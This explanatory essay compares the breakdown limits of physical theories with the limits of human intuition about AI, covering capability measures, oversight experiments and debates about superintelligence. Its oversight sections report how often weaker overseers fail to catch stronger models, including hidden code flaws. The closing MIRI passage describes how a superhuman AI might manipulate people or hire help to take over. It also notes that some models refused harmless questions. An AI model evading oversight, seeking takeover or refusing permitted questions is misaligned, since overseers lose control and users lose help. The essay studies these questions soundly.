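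The figure depends on the collision and on the form of the requirement. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) gives 870 GeV for an electron neutrino bouncing off an electron. A stricter requirement, which limits part of the amplitude to one half, would lower the 620 GeV figure to about 440 GeV. Some papers, such as *Lepton Flavor Violating Radion Decays in the Randall-Sundrum Scenario* (2008), give 300 GeV, but this is the momentum of each particle, so the total energy is again about 600 GeV.

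Physicists first stressed this problem in the early 1960s. In 1983 an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson, a particle with a mass of 80.4 GeV that Fermi's theory had left out. The neutron turns into a proton by emitting a W, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino, so the four particles don't meet at a single point as Fermi's theory assumed. At low energies the W travels such a short distance that the single point is an excellent approximation.

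We can now calculate that Fermi's theory gives an amplitude that is too large by a factor of about 1 + (Q/M)², where M is the mass of the W and Q is the momentum it carries, expressed as an energy. The error is 0.015% at 1 GeV and 1% at 8 GeV. At 80 GeV the amplitude is twice as large as it should be, and at 620 GeV, where the theory's answers become impossible, it is about 60 times too large. The theory therefore becomes badly wrong at about an eighth of that energy.

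The calculated limit showed that the theory had to fail by 620 GeV, but not how much earlier it would fail, because the Fermi constant depends on the ratio of the W's interaction strength to its mass. If the W interacted ten times more weakly and had a mass of only 8 GeV, beta decay would look almost the same and the theory would still start giving impossible answers at 620 GeV. But it would already be off by a factor of two at 8 GeV. Physicists could have discovered this only by looking for small deviations well below the calculated limit.

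Koberinski (2024), in *The Breakdown of Effective Field Theory in Particle Physics*, nevertheless counts the case as a success, since a limit on the order of 100 GeV is close to the masses of the W and its partner, the Z boson. That seems fair if we only need a rough estimate. Physicists later used the same kind of reasoning to argue that the theory of the W and Z would give impossible answers at around 1,000 GeV unless a Higgs boson or something else prevented it. In 2012 they found the Higgs boson at 125 GeV, again well below the limit.

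### Are the laws behind everyday life known?

Carroll uses effective field theory to argue that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life, meaning the rules for the particles and forces that make up ordinary objects. He doesn't claim that anyone can derive psychology or economics from these laws, or that physics is nearly finished.

Experiments at particle colliders have tested these rules up to about 100 GeV per particle. Everyday processes involve much lower energies. A chemical reaction typically takes a few electronvolts, and a proton in a speeding bullet has a kinetic energy of about a hundredth of an electronvolt. Carroll generously sets the upper limit of everyday life at 1 GeV, which also covers the nuclear reactions in the sun. For unknown physics above 100 GeV, E/Λ is therefore at most 1% in everyday life and less than a billionth in chemistry.

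Carroll argues that any unknown low-energy particle that interacted with electrons strongly enough to matter would also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles. Such collisions have ruled out any new particle lighter than about 40 GeV that interacts with known matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person's body in a lifetime, only about one interacts with it. A new force that acts over more than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity.

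Carroll offers this as a good reason for confidence rather than a proof. His argument assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold and that influences are local. He admits there could be a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produces it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles doesn't. He sees little reason to expect one. Adlam questions another assumption, that what happens at small distances always determines what happens at larger ones. She argues that we can accept quantum field theory without assuming this, but she doesn't claim to show that it is false.

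Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that effective theories provide a sound basis for a more careful version of scientific realism, the view that successful theories tell us what the world is like. We can believe what an effective theory implies about the scales where it works without believing what it implies about other scales. This realism is a response to the familiar argument that today's theories will probably turn out to be false, as past theories did.

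Laura Ruetsche replies in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018) that this only makes the sceptic's doubts "retreat a level". Koberinski explains that the methods of effective field theory can protect our beliefs against any future theory that fits the same framework, but that nothing guarantees the next theory will fit it.

In the case of Mercury, Wells's correction of R/r keeps Newton's ideas of space and time. A physicist who adopted it in 1860 would have predicted the orbits of Venus and the earth correctly but would not have known that moving clocks run slow. The framework turned out to be wrong, but the predictions remained good where astronomers had tested them. Ruetsche's objection is therefore more of a problem for Williams, who wants to know what the world is like, than for someone who only needs accurate predictions under familiar conditions. Carroll is somewhere in between, because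 he relies on a framework to rule out surprises in everyday situations that nobody has tested directly.

Koberinski thinks there is already evidence that the framework is failing. If we assume naturalness, the Higgs boson's mass implies that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, should break down at energies the Large Hadron Collider can reach. *Quantum gravity, effective fields and string theory* mentions optimistic predictions that put the limit at around 1,000 GeV. The collider has found no new physics of this kind. In *Λ and the limits of effective field theory* (2022), Koberinski and Chris Smeenk make a related argument from the energy of empty space and conclude that physicists can't always treat general relativity as an effective theory.

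Koberinski infers that the successor to the Standard Model probably won't be an effective field theory. But the failed prediction depended on naturalness, unlike the 620 GeV limit on Fermi's theory, so physicists could give up naturalness and keep the rest of effective field theory. The failure does show that an estimate based on naturalness deserves less trust than a limit at which probabilities exceed 100%. It doesn't weaken Carroll's argument, since the Standard Model has worked at higher energies than physicists expected.

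### What physicists need in order to find a limit

To find where a theory breaks down, physicists need a parameter they can measure without already knowing the right answer. For Newtonian mechanics, they can use an object's speed divided by the speed of light, which is easy to calculate for a car. Finding such a parameter isn't always this easy, even in physics. Weatherall (2022), in *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?*, argues that no single number always shows where the theory fails. The best candidates measure the curvature of spacetime, but for certain gravitational waves all of these measures are zero even though the curvature becomes large.

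Weatherall also describes a boundary inside rotating black holes beyond which the equations no longer determine what happens next. The curvature near this boundary isn't especially large, so a physicist who checked only the curvature would miss it. Such boundaries may be so unstable that they almost never form, but nobody has settled this.

Physicists also need to know how the error depends on the parameter. The error in Newton's formula for energy grows with the square of v/c, so it is a hundred times as large for an object moving ten times as fast. If the error were ¾(v/c) instead of ¾(v/c)², it would be 7.5% rather than 0.75% at a tenth of the speed of light, and ten million times larger for a car. Someone who knew only that Newton's formula gets worse at higher speeds couldn't tell whether it was accurate enough for a car or a rocket.

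Finally, physicists need a region where experiments can test both the old theory and the new one. At a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula is still nearly right, but a precise experiment can detect the missing 0.75% and so check both Einstein's formula and the rule for the error. Mercury's orbit provided such a test for gravity. For the weak force, beta decay agrees with both Fermi's theory and the theory of the W boson, and collisions at higher energies show where their predictions start to differ.

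Quantum gravity has no such region so far. Physicists usually expect general relativity to fail at around the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* (2025) argues that this length doesn't follow from the known equations alone, although it quotes the physicist Anthony Zee's view that theories "have the ability to announce their own eventual failure". To derive the length, physicists also have to assume that Planck's constant plays the same role for gravity as for the other forces. Even with that assumption, several of the usual arguments would show only that new physics appears at the Planck length or at some larger distance, just as the 620 GeV limit did for Fermi's theory.

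An experiment could settle the matter if the quantum correction to gravity were large enough to measure. For two objects a proton's width apart, the correction is less than one part in 10³⁸.

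## Is there a comparable measure for artificial intelligence?

For AI, the approximation to check is human intuition about what a system will do, and the error is the difference between what people expect and what happens. This differs from the system's own error rate, because people's intuition is right when a chatbot fails at something they all expected it to fail at. A measure like v/c would be a number that we can find before we know how a system behaves. It would need a rule for estimating the likely size of the error from that number, and a range of systems on which people can check the rule. Researchers already track several numbers that rise as AI improves.

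### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows roughly what it will be before training starts, and dividing it by the training compute of a familiar system gives a ratio with no units.

Compute predicts a language model's loss extremely well. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a 25% chance every time would have a loss of 1.39. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is the compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a million times halves it. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders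 of magnitude.

This formula can't hold forever, because it implies that the loss approaches zero, and no text is perfectly predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added a minimum loss of about 1.69 that no amount of training removes. OpenAI used a formula of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

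But people have no intuitions about loss. They want to know whether a model can do their accounts or find a flaw in their code, and specific abilities like these are much harder to predict than loss. The same report describes a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

For a few years, researchers argued about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed many that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a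 five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, *p*⁵ goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

They were right about the scoring, but someone who needs a sum done needs all five digits to be correct. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also found abilities that stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data to see how often abilities follow a predictable curve, and found a close fit to a simple straight-line law in only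 39% of cases.

Training compute has become a worse guide to performance because newer models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high effort on Humanity's First Exam. A set of four related questions counted as solved only if the model answered every question correctly on all four tries. With the same training compute, the model solved 63.1% of the sets at low effort and 80.5% at high effort. Nearly all of the gain came from text questions. The share solved rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures.

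### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure of what models can do might come closer than a measure of what went into them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is then:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

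Epoch fits each model's capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D) and steepness (α) to all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models even if they have never been run on the same benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 50%, and a model with a capability of 174 should score 80%.

Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the invented example shows roughly how a year of progress changes scores on a benchmark of medium difficulty.

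The scale has no natural zero, since Epoch fixed it by assigning scores to two older models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It also has no equivalent of the speed of light, a value near which a familiar way of thinking must fail. A system with a score of 202 would be about two years of progress beyond Claude Fable 5.2, but no one has found a rule for how much less accurate people's expectations become at that distance from the systems they know. Their expectations might be twice as inaccurate as they are now, or hardly any worse.

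Even among existing systems, the index is a poor guide to where people will be surprised. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the two highest scores on it. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra came first of 18 models and solved 92.4% of the sets, while Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth with 73.7%. (Anthropic's models sometimes refused harmless questions or never reached an answer, but even if those cases had counted as correct, Fable's figure would have been only 76.9%.)

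In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. Someone who knew only that two of these models held the highest scores ever measured might well have expected them to pass.

### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in a unit people already understand, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than humans do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times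 of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results.

From the formula in a note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a human time *t* is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. If β is ½ instead, its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less.

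This is the closest of the three measures to an expansion parameter. The ratio *t*/*h* is a pure number, and the formula turns it into the model's failure rate. People can use that rate to correct their expectations, but it doesn't measure how wrong their expectations would have been without it.

The formula also gives little information about any one task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of METR's tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. Knowing how long one of these tasks took a human was therefore not enough to predict whether GPT-5 would succeed at it.

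METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports that in November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

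The error bars have grown too, because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that researchers often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a human. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It has since added much longer tasks, but its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

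The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. This never changed the estimated doubling time by more than 10%. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as one tester normally differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the humans who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

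A steady doubling time doesn't settle the curve's shape. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data can't be used to choose between rival curves. It also notes that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and concludes that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

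Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By contrast, a tenfold increase in v/c multiplies the error in Newton's energy formula by about the same factor at any speed well below that of light.

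METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions, which a computer can mark. METR expects horizons for other valuable work to vary over several orders of magnitude. Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 33 times those OpenAI reports from its own research work and 41 times those Google reports from its own. Part of this gap is presumably due to messier tasks rather than any mistake in METR's measurements. But an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 33 is of little use to someone deciding what to hand over to an AI system, even if it was precise for software.

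### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Using one number to measure how far a system is from what people know assumes that systems can be placed along a line. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this assumption for intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They point out that much of the debate about AI takes such a line for granted. People speak of progress from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence, and a forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

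Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and no neutral way to list or weigh them. Suppose, with invented scores, that an AI system gets 95 for mathematics and 40 for vision, and a human gets 50 and 90. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the system wins by 78.5 to 62. If vision counts for 70%, the human wins by 78 to 56.5. They think that any overall score depends on choices like this, and that other, equally sensible choices are always possible.

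Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using humans as the standard doesn't help. The standard shifts, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It is also arguably arbitrary. Humans learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory and struggle with abstract logic, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that there is a single underlying capacity to measure instead. In humans, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities, but language models can beat the human average on these tests without having those other abilities.

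Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore propose distinguishing familiar from strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that its behaviour, or the mechanisms behind it, resemble ours. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI systems have a different architecture, did not evolve and have goals that their makers chose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect these systems to continue to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field. They consider this much more likely than a superintelligence that beats humans at virtually everything.

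This affects what people can infer from a system's mistakes. An image classifier may take a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no human would do. Critics treat such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that humans fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that wasn't fooled by them. They also cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers that made seemingly random errors were responding consistently to features of the images that humans can't see. A system's performance on one task, however bizarre or impressive, therefore doesn't show whether it has great general ability.

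Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people may fail to appreciate what it is doing. If so, strangeness would be a better parameter than capability, because it would relate directly to the errors people make. But strangeness has many aspects, such as speed, architecture and habits of thought, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer no way to measure it. They would presumably object to a single scale of strangeness for the same reasons they object to a single scale of intelligence.

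Their argument about weights is correct, but how much it matters depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. If every system that was better at mathematics was also better at vision, any choice of weights would rank the systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated.

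The abilities that benchmarks test are strongly correlated. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis for Epoch, Burnham (2025) found that one common factor accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. The next largest factor separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were then in the first group.

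A common factor doesn't have to be a common ability, though. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything because developers use more compute and try to improve every popular benchmark at once. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed would share a strong common factor among children aged 3 to 12, namely age, but tall eight-year-olds don't necessarily know more words than short ones. The index is therefore good at showing that a new model is better overall than last year's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is stronger when someone uses the index to predict what a particular model will be unable to do.

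Humanity's First Exam is a test of the second kind, and its results support them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time, and it got the same few questions wrong on nearly every try. It got through 16 answers without a mistake 92.4% of the time, compared with about 70% if its errors had been scattered at random.

People would have trouble guessing which questions those are. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between how well humans and models did. Humans did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for humans but among the hardest tasks for the models. The correlation might well be different for ordinary tasks, since the testers wrote the questions to make models fail. But even within the final test, models did slightly worse on questions that all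 four human testers solved (89%) than on those that one of them missed (93%).

Small changes to a question also affected the models' answers in ways that are hard to foresee. One set had four questions about spatial relations, which human reviewers had checked to confirm that they all used the same logic. Yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models gave 78 wrong answers to it in 108 tries, but only 11 wrong answers to the other three combined. Someone who had seen a model answer those three correctly would reasonably have expected it to answer the fourth.

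Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks by showing people how a model had answered one question and asking whether it would get another right. People generalised consistently enough to be predicted, but the models' abilities often followed a different pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a few good answers led people to trust them on too many other questions. In this experiment, the error in human judgment could therefore grow as systems improved. However, the study compared only a handful of models, too few to extrapolate a trend to stronger ones.

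### When a weaker judge assesses a stronger system

Physicists tested relativity where Newton's formula was still nearly right. The closest equivalent for AI is an experiment in which the judge is weaker than the system but the experimenters know the correct answers. Researchers can run such experiments today with a weak model, or a person who lacks some information, as the judge.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model label examples, with many mistakes, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the stronger model closed between the weak model's performance and what the stronger model would achieve with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 90% with correct labels but reaches 75% with the weak model's labels, it has closed half the gap. On standard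 language tasks, with a model at the level of GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, their best method closed nearly 80% of the gap. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the simple version of the method usually closed only about 10%.

These results show that a strong system can learn more from a poor teacher than the teacher knows, but they are weaker evidence about whether the teacher could tell that it had. The experimenters needed correct labels to calculate the gap, and nobody would have those for a task beyond every human's ability. Burns and colleagues also warn that a strong model might copy human mistakes more readily than those of a weak model, because it has learned from so much human writing.

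Experiments on debate test the judge more directly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two strong models a story and had them argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge read the arguments but not the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76% with debate.

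The judges in this experiment were intelligent enough to understand the text, but they could not see it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate both on tasks like this and on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still worked better than listening to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

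*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an error law. It treats oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and measures how often the overseer wins as the gap between them grows. The gap is in Elo points, the units used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means that the stronger side should win about ten times for each loss. The researchers also calculated the success rate of the best chain of overseers, a series of models that each check a somewhat stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% in finding a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game.

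This meets more of the physicists' requirements than anything else in the field. Researchers can measure the gap separately, have a curve that relates it to the error, and know the true outcome of each game. But the same gap gives a failure rate of about 48% in one game and about 91% in another. To apply the curve to a new kind of task, researchers would first have to find out which game the task resembles. The overseers were also AI models, whose weaknesses can be very different from ours, as Humanity's First Exam shows.

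People can still judge some open-ended work. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the tests useful. There is little reason to doubt their judgment, since designing such tests is their job and they are still better at it than the models. Their judgment doesn't show whether they would recognise a test better than any of them could have designed.

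## Do claims about superhuman AI fall outside the range of common sense?

METR's researchers were judging work worse than their own. Intuition mostly becomes reliable through practice with good feedback, and nobody has had any practice judging a mind far above the human level. This is the simplest reason to think claims about superintelligence fall outside the range of common sense.

Such a mind could also differ from people in ways that nothing in ordinary life resembles. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compares how much experience a doctor and a program could gain. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has had 100,000 visits after 20 years. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people in 3.6 hours. A program that learned from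 one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of almost 50,000 years of medical practice. People can also copy a program onto as many computers as they can afford. MIRI suggests picturing one rack of servers as several villages of Einsteins who quickly share anything one of them learns.

A person's strong feelings about superhuman AI can conflict. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalls repeatedly thinking "surely this can't be right" about the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine. Yet the idea came to dominate his thinking, even though he would have put its probability well below 50%. Given these conflicting reactions, his intuition probably didn't reflect how likely the scenario was.

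### The absurdity heuristic

People often dismiss forecasts about technology as absurd. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007), who co-founded MIRI, suggests that they judge an event less likely the less it resembles what usually happens. This mental shortcut generally works. It leads people to doubt that an object will fall upwards, for example, and very few objects do. But Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it misleads people.

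Sometimes people know the underlying laws and ignore them. Anyone who understands why most things fall can also calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise. People may also ignore statistics that conflict with a simple rule, such as "medicine cures". Finally, the world may change so much over the period in question that its familiar surface features are no guide. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the future usually looks absurd from fifty years away. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for telling investors that people would soon be able to speak across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved two years later.

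Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that anything can happen. He points out that many events of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but that none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. (A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version of the law, because physicists had not yet learned to count mass as energy. Even the law had a domain of validity.)

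Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, calling things absurd has predicted the future worse than saying "I don't know" would have. To see when this would be true, suppose we give a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she says "I don't know" by giving every prediction a 50% chance, her penalty is always 0.69. If she instead gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance, her penalty is 0.01 when the prediction fails and 4.6 when it comes true, so she does worse on average only if more than about 15% of them come true. But if she gives them no chance and even one comes true, her penalty is infinite. Yudkowsky is therefore right about people who take "absurd" to mean "impossible", but he may well be wrong about people who take it to mean "very unlikely".

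Commenters similarly objected that events which seemed absurd and then happened are a highly selected sample. One remembered a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half had come close to the truth. Neither side knew what share of absurd-sounding predictions came true, which is the figure that matters most.

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so in July 2025. A single event can't show that these forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Williams is sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, on the grounds that crazy things rarely happen, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most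 that believers are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction AI is heading.

### Which past cases count?

People can judge a claim by how often similar claims have been right, instead of by how absurd it feels. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, and call the set of similar cases a reference class. It works well for predicting when homework will be finished. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline finished 1 day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

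The LessWrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, by taw, applies this method to superhuman AI. It puts belief in superhuman AI in the same class as other beliefs in the coming of a new world and in almost omnipotent beings. By taw's count, such beliefs have never come true, so the post gives this one a very low probability.

The failure of every past prophecy of doom doesn't mean the next one has no chance of being right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of success of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures in a row, or about 1% after 100 failed prophecies. The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a correct prophecy of human extinction.

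The choice of reference class matters much more. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's set of past cases with its own. The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with earlier jumps in the speed of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson inferred that the next kind of growth would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. (Dividing 15 years by the earlier speed-ups, which range from 57 to 267 times, gives 3 to 14 weeks.) Yudkowsky himself would compare AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design. The same method can therefore lead people to expect almost nothing,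 an economy that doubles within weeks, or a change comparable to the origin of life.

Hanson and taw disagree partly because taw counts beliefs while Hanson counts events. Prophets could nearly always be wrong even if the world occasionally changed beyond recognition, since they might predict the wrong changes or the wrong dates.

Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when the past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, with much the same causes at work. A student's next essay meets this condition. Superhuman AI doesn't, because even the past events it might be compared to, such as the invention of farming and the evolution of brains, have little in common. A comment beneath taw's post explains that the condition matters because things that look alike usually share hidden features too, and those features determine what happens to them. Freezing the dead in the hope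 of reviving them resembles religious promises of eternal life in some ways and a heart transplant in others, and its prospects depend on which of the two shares more of its hidden features.

Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions. Hanson replied that he had never meant a single projection to end the discussion, and that the two ways of reasoning differ only in degree. Both use abstractions, and he asked Yudkowsky to check how well people had reasoned in the past with ones such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". This seems a fair request, because if superhuman AI is too unlike past cases for the outside view, no past cases can show that Yudkowsky's causal reasoning works there either.

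### Familiar minds and familiar machines

One argument against putting superhuman AI outside the range of common sense is that human intuition covers other minds as well as physical objects. According to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's "social brain" hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with one another. If so, people's intuitions about other minds, including those of rivals who lie, are among their most practiced.

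People also constantly deal with others who know far more than they do. A patient can't assess a surgeon's technique, but he can ask how her earlier patients fared and whether she gains anything by operating. Large firms and states can do many things that no individual could, and people have learned a lot about how these organizations behave.

Many claims about AI also concern ordinary matters. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, for instance in mining, meatpacking and the steamboat trade. To judge whether AI companies will do the same, people need to understand companies rather than superintelligence.

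Experts are human, and firms and states are made up of humans. A firm's employees need sleep, quarrel and leak documents, and its directors can be sent to prison. People's intuitions about powerful organisations may depend on such weaknesses without their realising it. AI systems already combine abilities in ways that no human does, so experience with clever people may not prepare anyone for them.

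### Cats, emus and visitors in robes

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski draws on everyday experience in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. He accepts that nothing in nature limits intelligence to the human level, and says that someone who had only seen animals might think nothing could be faster than a cheetah, until they saw a motorcycle.

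Cegłowski doubts that a superhuman AI would be able to take over, or would want to. He argues that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, and that Einstein would have had to use force and might have struggled. He also notes that Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to wipe out emus in the 1930s and failed. On motivation, he says the most intelligent person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around and played World of Warcraft.

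MIRI replies that a program with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat. It also argues that people are easier to influence than cats, because they act on what others tell them. As for the emus, it expects the more intelligent side to win in the long run. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emus also fared worse later, when hunters claimed bounties on about 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. Companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that solve many kinds of problem, but none to build the perfect World of Warcraft player.

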